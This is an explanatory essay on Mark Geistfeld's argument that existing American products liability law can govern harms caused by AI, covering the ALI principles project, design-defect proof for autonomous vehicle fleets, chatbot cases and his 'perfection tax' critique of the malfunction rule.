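# Mark Geistfeld on products liability for harms caused by AI

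## Geistfeld's position and the American law it builds on

Mark Geistfeld, a professor at New York University School of Law, writes about who should pay when artificial intelligence injures someone. His field is tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them, and particularly products liability, the tort rules that make commercial sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. He argues that these rules, with some adaptation, can govern harms caused by AI, and that the United States does not need a separate liability regime for them.

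Geistfeld stated his position most briefly in May 2026, on the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast episode *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. He was discussing a project he leads for the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose restatements and principles courts often follow. He preferred to describe the project as "what the existing law as adapted to the new technology would require," rather than what the law ought to be, as the host had suggested. He said that rules invented from scratch would be too contentious for the ALI's members to approve, and that judges would have no reason to defer to them, because the ALI's expertise lies in drawing conclusions from existing legal materials.

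Some of his adaptations are modest, but others are substantial. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, even argues that the ALI misread its own earlier rule when it restated products liability in 1998.

Geistfeld came to the subject through self-driving cars, which people around 2015 expected to take over the highways within a couple of years. In *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2025) recalls that working out who would be liable for a crash felt like "a comprehensive final examination on product liability law". The work led to a long article in the *California Law Review* in 2017, "A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles". In spring 2020 the European Commission commissioned a survey of how existing tort law would treat AI. Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch compared the European systems, and Geistfeld wrote the American part. They finished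 that November, but the study by Geistfeld, Karner and Koch (2023), *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, came out in print only three years later. Geistfeld's 2025 casebook has 51 problems on AI, each of which explains a technology and then has law students apply ordinary doctrine to it.

### The ALI project

According to Geistfeld on the podcast, the project began at a conference in Palo Alto after the release of ChatGPT. The hosts, Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, worried that AI companies thought they were not bound by any rules until the federal government passed some. Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars came to explain that the companies were already subject to tort liability. Some people in the industry then wanted the rules spelled out, and Geistfeld drew up a proposal with people from the industry and Carnegie.

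The ALI's Council approved the project in October 2024, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School later joined Geistfeld in the drafting. About sixty advisers comment on the drafts. The list in the ALI's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* includes lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as judges, academics and practising litigators. Industry played a part in the project's origins, which is a fair reason to read the drafts with some care. Geistfeld would reply that a one-sided text would lose its influence with courts.

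The American Law Institute (ALI) usually writes restatements, which set out in numbered rules what courts have already decided. For AI there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated", Geistfeld said in the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The ALI's AI project is therefore a set of "principles". Like a restatement, it has rules, comments and illustrations, but in the reporter's notes the drafters derive their conclusions from older doctrine, where a restatement would cite cases that reached them. Courts are free to ignore either kind of document, but a principle supported by few decisions depends more on the quality of its argument. The project's first phase covers bodily injury and property damage, and leaves copyright, defamation and privacy to other projects.

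The advisers discussed Preliminary Draft No. 2 on June 26, 2026. According to the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026), its first chapter is almost entirely new and builds the project around AI models and systems, whereas the earlier draft used the term computer algorithms. Another chapter covers the line between products and services. The draft does not yet define a defect, so Geistfeld's writing on that subject is his own scholarship, on which the ALI has taken no position. The ALI scheduled the next project meeting for October 30, 2026. The Council and then the members must still approve a finished draft. Geistfeld expects the whole work to take a decade, but he expects courts to cite the drafts long before then.

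### Negligence, strict liability and defect

An injured person who sues a company for negligence must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require that proof. Products liability is strict in a limited sense. The plaintiff need not prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was defective. Strict enterprise liability, which Geistfeld opposes for AI, has no defect requirement and makes a business pay for all the injuries its activity or product causes.

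The modern rule grew out of mass production. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary buyers could hardly find out what had gone wrong on an assembly line, while the manufacturer could test its goods and spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices. In 1965 the ALI wrote the rule into Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under its consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

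Lawyers now sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its blueprint. Sharkey's example is a cola bottle that explodes in someone's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint, so every unit shares it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that is not obvious. The ALI adopted this scheme in its 1998 restatement of products liability, the Third Restatement.

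A plaintiff can also win with very little evidence. Suppose someone has thrown away the glass from the bottle, so nobody can find the fracture. The malfunction doctrine lets the plaintiff prove a defect from the way the product failed, without identifying the flaw. Sound soda bottles do not explode in the hand. If the plaintiff can also rule out the likely alternatives, such as a fall on the way home from the shop, a jury may infer that the bottle was defective when the company sold it.

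Consumer expectations are less help with design. Few car buyers have any definite idea of how a door frame should bend in a side impact at forty miles an hour. For design cases most courts therefore use some form of the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a safer alternative would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented:

defective if B < ΔP × L

Here B is the cost of the safer design, ΔP is the reduction in the probability of injury, and L is the loss if the injury happens. Suppose an electric heater has no switch to cut the power when it tips over. Adding one would cost $3 per heater and lower the chance of a serious fire over the heater's life from 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. A fire does $400,000 of damage on average. Then ΔP is 0.00003, and ΔP × L is $12. The switch costs less than $12, so the heater without it is defective.

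B includes inconvenience to buyers as well as parts and labour. If the switch also trips on thick carpet, and buyers would pay $10 to avoid that nuisance, B rises to $13 and the original design passes. Much of the dispute in real design cases is over numbers of this kind, and over whether the plaintiff has identified a real alternative at all. The Third Restatement requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, but Sharkey says most courts have not fully adopted this requirement.

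According to Geistfeld, most courts have put the risk-utility test inside the consumer expectations framework, so that they weigh costs and risks to protect what consumers may fairly expect of a product. Older casebooks instead treat the two tests as rivals, one strict and the other close to negligence. Geistfeld calls the courts' approach "strict products liability 2.0". The label matters to his larger argument because law that has already adapted to one big change can more plausibly adapt to another.

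### Why opacity looks like a threat

All of this law requires the plaintiff to show that something was wrong with the product or the company's conduct. That is hard to show with modern AI. A neural network's decisions depend on an enormous number of numerical values set during training, rather than on rules that engineers wrote line by line, and even the developer often cannot say why those values produced a particular output.

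When a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian, there is no obvious manufacturing defect if its software is an exact copy of the software in every other robot of the model, because nothing departs from the blueprint. For a design defect, the plaintiff needs a value for ΔP. To get one, they must name a change in the training or architecture and estimate how many such collisions it would have prevented, without knowing what caused this one. A negligence claim similarly requires the plaintiff to identify which of the developer's many choices was careless. The malfunction doctrine does not require the plaintiff to find the flaw, but it works for the bottle because sound bottles practically never explode. A robot that recognises pedestrians correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 may be performing as its makers expected even when it fails.

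A plaintiff who proves a defect must also prove that it caused the injury, and when a system behaves probabilistically, that causal link may be only a probability. On the podcast, Geistfeld compared this to drug cases, where a court may know that 3% of patients suffer a side effect but not why those patients did and others did not. He expects causation to be among the hardest and most contentious issues in the project. He pointed out that if the ordinary rules of proof defeat every claim, the developer's duty of care has no practical effect.

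Many tort scholars have concluded from all this that plaintiffs will ordinarily be unable to prove either negligence or a defect, and that the law should simply make commercial distributors of AI pay for the harm. Geistfeld describes this as the mainstream view in a paper summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks the difficulty is real but overstated. For vehicles, he would address it with fleet data, meaning the combined crash and driving records of all vehicles that run the same operating system. He said on the podcast that some cases will probably still require "targeted rules of strict liability". That is a sizeable concession from someone who wants to work with existing law, and how much it weakens his position depends on how many cases need such rules.

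### Is software a product at all?

The law of defect applies only if a product caused the harm. If a service caused it, such as a lawyer's advice or a doctor's diagnosis, the plaintiff has to prove negligence. For decades courts mostly treated software as a service, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) recount, and handled disputes about it through the user's contract. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. Geistfeld says its drafters declined to write a rule for software because there were too few relevant cases. Courts have not developed a consistent rule either. Asaf Lubin surveyed the law of all fifty states and found "widespread doctrinal inconsistencies", according to the abstract in Barnold Law's *Software* (2024).

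Geistfeld's casebook presents the matter as a predicate question that courts are only starting to confront, and teaches it partly through new cases on social media platforms. On the podcast he explained why the old line between tangible and intangible things had worked. A manufacturer's safety decisions are built into the object it sells, so a court can examine a ladder and decide whether it is safe enough without asking how the company behaved. The quality of a lawyer's advice, however, depends on the care and judgment that went into it. Tangibility was therefore a proxy for whether a thing can be evaluated apart from its supplier's conduct.

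That explanation suits software well enough, but it is harder to apply to information. In the litigation over social media addiction, a federal court in California took what Drug & Device Law (2025) calls a "defect-specific" approach, examining the platforms function by function. In Geistfeld's summary of the early social media cases, a complaint about the content of information concerned a service, while a complaint about how it was delivered could concern a product.

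*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) applied a similar distinction to chatbots. The suit followed the death of Sewell Setzer III, a boy of fourteen who killed himself after talking at length with a Character.AI chatbot. *The Non-Product Defense* reports that the court treated the app as a product, not a service, for the purposes of the product claims. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* reads the ruling as attaching liability to how the developer designed the app, including weak age checks and the failure to detect talk of self-harm, and not to what the chatbot said. The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. This was a trial court's ruling on whether the suit could go forward. It did not find the app defective, and it does not bind other courts.

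Geistfeld doubts that a line between content and delivery can hold for AI, because an AI model outputs only information. If supplying information is always a service, that output can never be a product. The ALI's drafters tried to draw a better line, but their advisers were lukewarm about this first attempt. In October 2026, Geistfeld published a new version under his own name. Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026) carries the abstract.

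Geistfeld now separates two kinds of content. Representational content states an existing fact and is either true or false, and a company that supplies it commercially implies that it is true. Judgment-based content depends on the supplier's discretion, and its quality can be assessed only by examining how the supplier used that discretion. Sellers of ordinary products also implicitly promise that the product will perform reasonably safely. An AI output works like a product when its safety rests on an implied representation, that it is true or reasonably safe, which a court can check without examining the developer's conduct. Marketing a companion chatbot to teenagers implies that its conversations with them will be reasonably safe, so its outputs, taken together, work like a product. A short story written by AI carries no implied representation that it is true, and works like a service.

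This goes beyond *Garcia* as AI Standard of Care reads it, because it makes what the chatbot said part of the product. It also fits awkwardly with some older law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a product, after two people who relied on it ate mushrooms they had picked and needed liver transplants. Whether a mushroom is poisonous is plainly a question of fact, so the book's contents would seem to be a product under Geistfeld's test. Sharkey, who is his colleague at New York University and an adviser to the ALI project, would avoid sorting information altogether. She would let a claim proceed as a product claim when it arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and she thinks AI qualifies because of the scale at which it can do harm. Her approach is easier to apply to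 a large chatbot than to a specialised program with few users.

The cases are moving towards products liability, but the law is not settled. Geistfeld noted on the podcast that newspapers reported the spring 2026 jury verdicts in social media addiction suits as products liability cases. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the complaint in *Raine*, over a child's use of ChatGPT, also describes the chatbot as a consumer product. AI companies still argue that they provide a service, but Drug & Device Law's *AI Enters the Exam Room* (2026) suggests this defence may fail if courts keep following the social media and chatbot rulings. By September 2026 Michael Celone and colleagues had written that American courts "increasingly subject AI systems to products liability", in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). A European Union directive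 expressly classifies software as a product. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would classify AI systems as products, but Drug & Device Law considers it unlikely to pass.

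## Proving a design defect when the software's decisions cannot be explained

Once a court accepts that software is a product, the injured person still has to show what was wrong with its design. Geistfeld's 2017 article on autonomous vehicles proposes a way to do this without explaining any particular decision by the software. The proposal covers vehicles that need no human supervision. He thinks ordinary negligence law works well enough where a person has to watch the road. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey 2023) gives the example of Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in 2016 when his Tesla, in Autopilot mode, hit a truck that had turned across its path. Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip, and the car had warned him seven times. A court can judge his conduct as it would any other inattentive driver's.

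### One driver for the whole fleet

When a human driver crashes, a court reconstructs what that person saw and did, because another driver might have acted differently. Autonomous vehicles in the same fleet share an operating system, the software that determines how each vehicle steers, brakes and responds to traffic. Geistfeld therefore treats the operating system as the single driver of the whole fleet, and calls this "systemized driving".

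If a vehicle crashes while its hardware and software are working as intended, the same way of driving produced both that crash and all the fleet's uneventful trips. Geistfeld concludes that a court should judge this way of driving by its overall results, using fleet data as evidence. No one then has to work out why the software failed to brake in a particular crash.

Geistfeld argues that a manufacturer satisfies its duty to design a reasonably safe operating system if premarket testing data sufficiently show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer must also warn buyers about the remaining risk of a crash. If it does both, it is not liable for the design when a fully functioning vehicle crashes. This protection does not cover broken sensors, programming errors or hacking, because a vehicle with one of those problems is not fully functioning.

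The idea of a single driver is mostly right, but each software update changes the driver. Ten million miles on last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the old record.

Fleet data also cannot show who caused a particular collision. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, shares Geistfeld's confidence in existing law but focuses on individual crashes. In December 2017 a Cruise test car in San Francisco began to change lanes at twelve miles an hour, turned back when a minivan ahead slowed down, and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, who sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey argues that courts can infer fault from the detailed logs such vehicles keep, without finding a faulty line of code. A good safety record for the whole Cruise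 fleet would not have shown a jury whether the car or Nilsson was to blame, so courts would still have to reconstruct some individual crashes under Geistfeld's approach.

### What "twice as safe" takes to prove

Suppose conventional cars have 4 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that is at least twice as safe would have at most 2. A low count can be due to chance, so the last column of the table gives a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of underlying crash rates that fit the count.

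| | Injury crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 15 | 10 million | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.5 |
| Large trial | 150 | 100 million | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Weaker fleet | 250 | 100 million | 2.5 | 2.2 to 2.8 |

The small trial's crash rate is good, but the trial covers too few miles to show that the fleet meets the standard, since the true rate could be as high as 2.5. Ten times as many miles at the same rate would narrow the range enough for the fleet to pass. A civil court might accept less evidence, because it normally asks only whether a fact is more likely than not, and the small trial's figures suggest that the fleet probably meets the standard. Someone has to choose the level of confidence required, and that choice would determine the outcome of many cases.

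A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need ten years to cover 100 million miles. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so their rate takes even longer to measure. If conventional cars killed one person per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 740 million miles without a death before the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its death rate fell to half that rate. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites a 2016 paper on this problem, which argues that side-by-side comparisons will not be enough and that other measures of safety will be necessary.

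Many of the test miles must be driven on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. Geistfeld wrote about this in Time in April 2018, shortly after an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. A Senate bill would have removed tort claims for physical harm during testing until federal safety standards were in place, which he thought would take at least three to five years. He objected that the bill would make road users guinea pigs. He wrote that if Congress had to limit manufacturers' liability to help the technology develop, it should require them to compensate injured people, at least in part. Congress had done something similar in 1986, with a tax on childhood vaccines that funds compensation for vaccine injuries.

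The human crash rate is no easier to measure. According to *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a fair test has to control for roads, weather, traffic, drivers and the vehicles themselves. A robotaxi, such as one of Waymo's, is typically a new car with automatic emergency braking and stability control. The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and twenty-year-old cars in bad weather. If sober people driving new cars on the same streets have 3 injury crashes per million miles instead of 4, the threshold falls to 1.5, and the fleet in the large trial, whose interval is 1.3 to 1.8, no longer clearly passes. The phrase "conventional vehicles" does not specify which of these groups a court should use.

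The weaker fleet in the table is safer than human drivers but misses the threshold, which does not by itself make its design defective. Meeting the threshold is sufficient to satisfy the design duty, but not necessary. When a manufacturer misses it, the plaintiff must still prove a defect under the risk-utility test by identifying a safer design that was worth its cost.

### The federal rules

Courts in fifty states could answer these questions about miles, baselines and confidence differently. Geistfeld thinks this uncertainty slows a technology that would save lives, and he wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to resolve it with two rules. One would govern premarket testing and specify, for example, how many miles a fleet must drive in cities and on freeways, and in what conditions. The other would govern disclosure of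 the remaining crash risk, which Geistfeld would express through the cost of insuring the vehicle.

Pankey counts three rules because she lists software updates separately. But she also describes updates as a supplement to the testing requirement, which fits Geistfeld's count of two. Updates fix problems that testing missed. In Pankey's example, a vehicle already on the market hits a black cat on a black road, a situation that never came up in testing. The manufacturer learns from the data and sends a correction to every vehicle it has sold.

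In most states, a manufacturer that complied with the federal rules would also satisfy the matching tort duties. In the other states, federal law would override any state claim that demanded something different. The manufacturer would still be strictly liable for malfunctioning hardware, programming errors and, with some qualification, hacking. It could still face claims over design choices and warnings that affect whether people deploy the vehicle safely. It would also be negligent if it broke the federal rules or protected its customers at the expense of bystanders.

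Geistfeld's rules would eliminate the claim that a working operating system should have driven better. As sensors and code become more reliable, a larger share of the remaining crashes will involve vehicles that were working properly, so the rules would displace more of tort law over time than at first.

NHTSA moved slowly at first. In March 2022 it issued what it called a first-of-its-kind rule for automated vehicles, but the rule mainly extended existing occupant protection standards to vehicles without steering wheels. Pankey took this as a sign that reform on Geistfeld's scale was unlikely to come soon. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, suggests that the agency take a more active role by using the industry's own data tracking and simulation tools to revise its rules repeatedly. There is good reason to prefer this to a fixed multiple of conventional safety, because conventional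 cars are also improving and, if autonomous vehicles take over the roads, there will eventually be few human drivers left to compare them with.

### Can a court compare two versions of a learning system?

If a fleet misses the threshold, fleet data no longer avoid the problem of proving a design defect in software whose decisions cannot be explained. Robert Rabin, a torts scholar at Stanford, thinks judges and juries are ill equipped to assess alternative designs for systems that learn. Abraham and Rabin (2019) proposed a new compensation regime instead in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*.

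Plaintiffs cannot always avoid this difficulty by relying on consumer expectations. In *Harcourt v. Tesla*, a toddler climbed into a newly bought Model X and started it, and the car struck the child's mother. Mallory Harcourt sued on the consumer expectations test alone and gave up the risk-utility theory. According to Notice Registry's summary, a California appeals court held in 2026 that ordinary consumers could not form minimum safety expectations about so unusual an event in so complex a car. Harcourt lost without the jury weighing the car's design. The case did not involve autonomous driving, but a court could easily respond the same way to a strange crash by an autonomous vehicle.

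The best reply to Rabin is that a court can compare how two designs perform without understanding how they work. Suppose the manufacturer of the weaker fleet, which has 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, had already tested another version of the software that had 2.2. Releasing that version would have cost an extra $5 million, but it would have prevented 150 crashes over 500 million miles. At an average of $60,000 in damage per crash, that would have saved $9 million. Because the saving exceeds the extra cost, the version on the road is defective under the risk-utility test, and the plaintiff can show this without a witness who can explain the neural network. An earlier release, a competitor's fleet or the same software with a lower speed limit might serve equally well as the alternative design.

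This works only if the plaintiff can get the manufacturer's test results, and it leaves a serious problem with causation. The fleet would have had 1,250 crashes over those 500 million miles. Even if the better software caused no new crashes, it would have prevented only 12% of them. A plaintiff with only fleet data can therefore prove the defect and still lose, because the better software probably would not have prevented the plaintiff's crash.

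Simulation may help if the vehicle recorded what its sensors detected. An expert could then run the alternative software on the recording and see whether it brakes in time. This would make the individual crash relevant again, as Casey would want, without requiring anyone to explain the software's reasoning. Where no such test is possible, a defect is harder to prove. On the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, Geistfeld said that defeating every claim for lack of proof would be a problem under several state constitutions, but he warned against giving plaintiffs "a free pass" just because proof is difficult.

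### Good averages and cheap fixes

A fleet can also meet the standard on average and still handle one situation badly. Suppose that in 20 of the 150 crashes in the large trial, the vehicles misjudged cyclists while turning left. Those crashes do $1.2 million of damage, at $60,000 each, and a fix would cost $100,000. The design is plainly defective under the risk-utility test, but the manufacturer has met its design duty under Geistfeld's standard because the fleet is already twice as safe as conventional cars.

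Some failures of this kind are easy to identify. The system in the Uber car that killed Herzberg could not brake in an emergency if braking would only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. It relied on the safety driver to do that, and she was allegedly streaming a television show on her phone. Uber's car was a test vehicle, so it would not have qualified for Geistfeld's protection, but a lawyer could criticise that design choice without knowing anything about machine learning. It would be odd for the law to ignore such a choice just because the fleet otherwise drove well.

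Geistfeld could reply in two ways. First, his proposed rules require updates, so a manufacturer that learns of the problem with cyclists after the vehicles go on sale must correct it. Second, a fix that looks cheap may cause trouble elsewhere. Vehicles that hesitate longer before turning left may be hit from behind more often, and only data on the modified fleet can reveal the net effect. This is a good reason to make the plaintiff test the proposed fix across the whole system, but a poor reason to reject the claim when the manufacturer's own tests showed before the sale that the fix worked. The protection seems too broad here. Casey calls a blanket safe harbour for vehicles that reach a safety threshold "fatally flawed", and Geistfeld's narrower one still covers the cyclists' case.

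Families for Safe Streets, an advocacy group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in traffic, has a proposal that partly addresses the problem of averages hiding poor performance. In Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group calls for autonomous vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse than human drivers in any one "operational design domain", meaning the places and conditions in which the vehicle can operate. The second requirement would expose a fleet that drives well in sunshine but badly in rain. It might not help the cyclists, because their crashes could still be hidden in the average for city streets.

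The tenfold requirement can keep automated vehicles off the road even when they are safer than human drivers. As Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* explains, a target that is too lenient lets automated vehicles cause additional crashes, but one that is too strict keeps them from preventing crashes by human drivers. With the invented figures, the group would allow only 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, so the fleet in the large trial would stay off the road. For every 100 million miles that people drove instead, there would be 400 injury crashes rather than 150.

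The group proposes a test that vehicles must pass before full-scale commercial deployment. In tort law, a fleet that falls short of Geistfeld's threshold can keep driving, but its manufacturer has to defend the design in court. A court could therefore demand a wider margin than a licensing agency without causing as much delay, although manufacturers would presumably respond to the extra claims by raising prices or launching later. If NHTSA made the threshold a condition of sale, this difference between tort law and licensing would largely disappear.

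### Chatbots and AI agents

Chatbots lack both of the numbers that Geistfeld's standard for vehicles requires. Police and insurers record car crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable record of conversations that end in injury, and it is unclear what amount of chatbot use would be equivalent to a million miles of driving. Often there is also no human baseline, because a general-purpose model may correct a computer program and then discuss a medical symptom, and no single occupation provides a standard for both.

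On the podcast, Geistfeld took a different approach to AI agents that deal with people, for example in online financial transactions. He suggested, as a plausible starting point, holding such an agent to the standard of a reasonable human being. He thinks the black box is irrelevant in these cases. A court could compare the agent's behaviour with what a careful person would have done, and would no more need to look inside the model than inside a human defendant's head.

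Geistfeld treats such agents differently from vehicles in two ways. First, each act is judged separately, so an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account could create liability even if it makes fewer mistakes than a human clerk. Second, an agent has to meet only a human standard of care, whereas a fleet of vehicles has to be twice as safe to qualify for protection. Geistfeld explained that such agents are meant only to replace human labour, not to make the world safer. But a robotaxi also replaces a human driver's labour, so his explanation does not clearly show why a passenger's claim should depend on the fleet's average safety when a bank customer's claim depends on the individual mistake.

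Geistfeld relies on foreseeable types of failure to assess the design of the models themselves. A developer that trains a diagnostic system only on data from white men can foresee that the system will perform badly for other patients, even if the developer cannot predict any particular wrong diagnosis. A developer can also foresee that someone will ask a chatbot how to build a bioweapon, so it should install a filter. Responsibility depends on who controls the relevant choice. The developer of the underlying model selects most of the training data, while a company that adapts the model for law firms or banks is responsible for the data it adds. The company that deploys a system may be the only one able to monitor its use.

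These examples give a plaintiff a specific precaution to point to, and new disclosure laws could reveal more. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish information about the safety measures for their most powerful models. Geistfeld hopes that liability rules can build on these laws and encourage developers to compete on safety. If several developers describe a working safeguard that a competitor left out, an injured person has good evidence that a safer design was feasible.

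The risk-utility test compares one design with another, so a court can apply it without a human baseline. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated conversations with distressed teenagers, and its chatbot responds dangerously in 12 of them without a certain safeguard and in 3 with it. A court could weigh that improvement against the cost of the safeguard. But the plaintiff would still need an estimate of how often dangerous responses lead to physical harm, which simulated conversations cannot provide. Where no reliable estimate exists, Geistfeld's targeted rules of strict liability may be the only way to keep the developer's duty enforceable.

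## When an AI failure counts as a malfunction, and what a warning changes

Geistfeld's 2017 scheme distinguishes malfunctions, including hacking, from crashes by a working vehicle. The manufacturer is strictly liable for malfunctions, but a good fleet record and an adequate warning protect it from liability when a working vehicle crashes. This distinction is harder to make when software learns from data. An engineer who enters a distance in feet where the program needs metres has made a programming error. But if the vehicles misjudge cyclists because few cyclists appeared in the training data, every line of code may be correct, and the failure looks more like a weak design. Mislabelled training images are somewhere in between. The classification matters because a plaintiff who proves a malfunction does not have to identify a safer design.

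### Hacking

In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, used a laptop and a phone at home to disable a Jeep Cherokee travelling at seventy miles an hour near St. Louis. Their friend Andy Greenberg was driving it as part of an experiment. Duplechin, in *The Emerging Intersection of Products Liability, Cybersecurity, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), reports that the pair could identify as many as 471,000 vehicles with vulnerable systems.

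A standard argument for strict liability is that the manufacturer can inspect a car's security and buyers cannot. Geistfeld nevertheless attaches "an important caveat" to strict liability for hacking, which the abstract of his 2017 article does not explain. A caveat could be justified because hacking, unlike a broken sensor, involves a criminal, so a court may ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the attack. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also makes liability depend on foreseeability. Another possible justification is that one flaw in a shared operating system can expose a whole fleet at once. RAND warns that some large attacks may be uninsurable, and a manufacturer that cannot buy insurance cannot easily spread the cost among its customers.

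Duplechin, a mass-torts lawyer, would rely on negligence instead. He would require "utmost care" over the security of cars that passengers cannot override, and ordinary reasonable care where a human can take the wheel. Peck, in a 2022 *Hastings Law Journal* article, wants new standards that follow what consumers reasonably expect. The choice of rule matters most when a hacker gets past excellent security, because the manufacturer would have to pay under strict liability but would probably win under Duplechin's rule.

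### An insurance premium as a warning

Buyers need some practical advice. Pankey suggests, for example, that a manufacturer would tell them to avoid gravel back roads and bad visibility. But the warning must also cover the risk that remains when buyers follow every instruction. To convey that risk, Geistfeld would have the manufacturer disclose, before the sale, the annual risk-adjusted premium for insuring the vehicle.

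The same system drives every vehicle in an autonomous fleet, so insurers can set one premium for the fleet from its crash record. One premium would not work for an ordinary model of car, because an insurer charges a teenager more than a careful fifty-year-old. Suppose each vehicle in the fleet drives 12,000 miles a year and an injury crash does $60,000 of damage. A fleet with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles then causes $1,080 of expected harm per vehicle each year. If the insurer adds 20% for its own costs, the premium is about $1,300. The premium would be $2,160 at 2.5 crashes per million miles and about $3,460 at 4, the hypothetical rate for conventional cars.

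Buyers who don't understand crash rates can compare those premiums. A premium reflects both how often crashes happen and how much harm they do. An insurer that sets it too low loses money, so it is more trustworthy than most claims in car advertisements.

The premium is still a rough measure of danger. Expensive sensors raise the cost of repairs, and therefore the premium, without making the car less safe. Frequent scrapes and rare deaths can lead to the same premium, though many buyers would not regard them as equally bad. The premium also reflects only the losses that the policy covers, so it would understate the danger to pedestrians if nobody had to compensate them for their injuries.

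### The perfection tax

All of this assumes that a fully functioning vehicle can crash. In his July 2026 paper, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld argues that the Third Restatement's definition of a malfunction could undermine that assumption.

Almost all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, where a unit departs from its intended design. The Third Restatement therefore also defines a malfunction as a departure from the manufacturer's manifest intent, meaning what the manufacturer evidently meant the product to do.

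Defining a malfunction as a departure from the manufacturer's intent works for an airbag, which the manufacturer means to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it inflates exactly as specified and the passenger is still hurt, there is no malfunction. According to Geistfeld, AI safeguards are different because developers typically code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the developer intends the safe outcome itself. Every harm that the safeguard fails to prevent is then a departure from intent, and the developer is strictly liable for it even if the safeguard was well designed and the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. It would also undo his 2017 scheme, because every crash would count as a malfunction and a good fleet record would be no defence.

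Geistfeld's solution is to define a malfunction by performance. He reads section 402A as a tort warranty, an implied promise that the product will not perform more dangerously than consumers expect. Under an ordinary contract warranty, traditionally only someone who had dealt directly with the seller could sue, the seller could disclaim the promise, and the buyer had to give notice of the problem. These limits make it a poor remedy for injuries, and the tort warranty has none of them. But consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a safeguard to eliminate all risk, so a harm within the risk they were told about is not a malfunction.

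Suppose a chatbot's answers about household chemicals would poison 100 people a year. The developer adds a filter that prevents 90 of the poisonings, and one of the ten people still poisoned sues.

| Definition of malfunction | No warning | Clear warning that some dangerous answers get through |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from manifest intent, as Geistfeld reads it | Malfunction, because the developer meant the filter to block the answer | Still a malfunction, because the warning does not change the filter's purpose |
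| Performance more dangerous than consumers expect | Malfunction if ordinary users would expect the filter to catch the answer | No malfunction, because users know that the filter misses some |

If the developer gave no warning, the outcome under the expectations test is hard to predict. Few people know how often chatbot filters fail, and a court might hold that they have no definite expectations, much as the California court did when Mallory Harcourt sued Tesla. Even if the developer had warned that the filter occasionally misses things, it would still be strictly liable if a botched update switched the filter off for a weekend, because that warning would not lead people to expect no filter at all.

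How far the tax would discourage safeguards depends on what a company owes if it leaves them out. Suppose each poisoning costs $100,000. Under the intent definition, the company with the filter owes $1 million for the ten failures. A company without a filter has no such malfunction, but its 100 victims can sue over the design. If they prove that leaving out the filter was a defect, each can also show that the filter would probably have prevented the injury, and together they recover $10 million, so the filter is still worth installing.

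The result changes if the best available filter prevents only 40 of the 100 poisonings. A company that installs it owes $6 million for the other 60. A company that leaves it out may owe nothing, because no victim can show from the overall figures that the filter would probably have prevented their poisoning. Even if experts reran the conversations and identified the 40 people the filter would have protected, that company would owe only $4 million. The perfection tax is therefore a serious problem for modest safeguards, which may be the only ones available for a new technology.

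### Would courts read "intent" so literally?

An airbag's manufacturer wants to protect passengers, but courts judge the airbag by its specification rather than by that wider purpose. A court could treat a chatbot filter the same way and conclude that the developer intended to release a filter that stopped about 90% of poisonings in testing.

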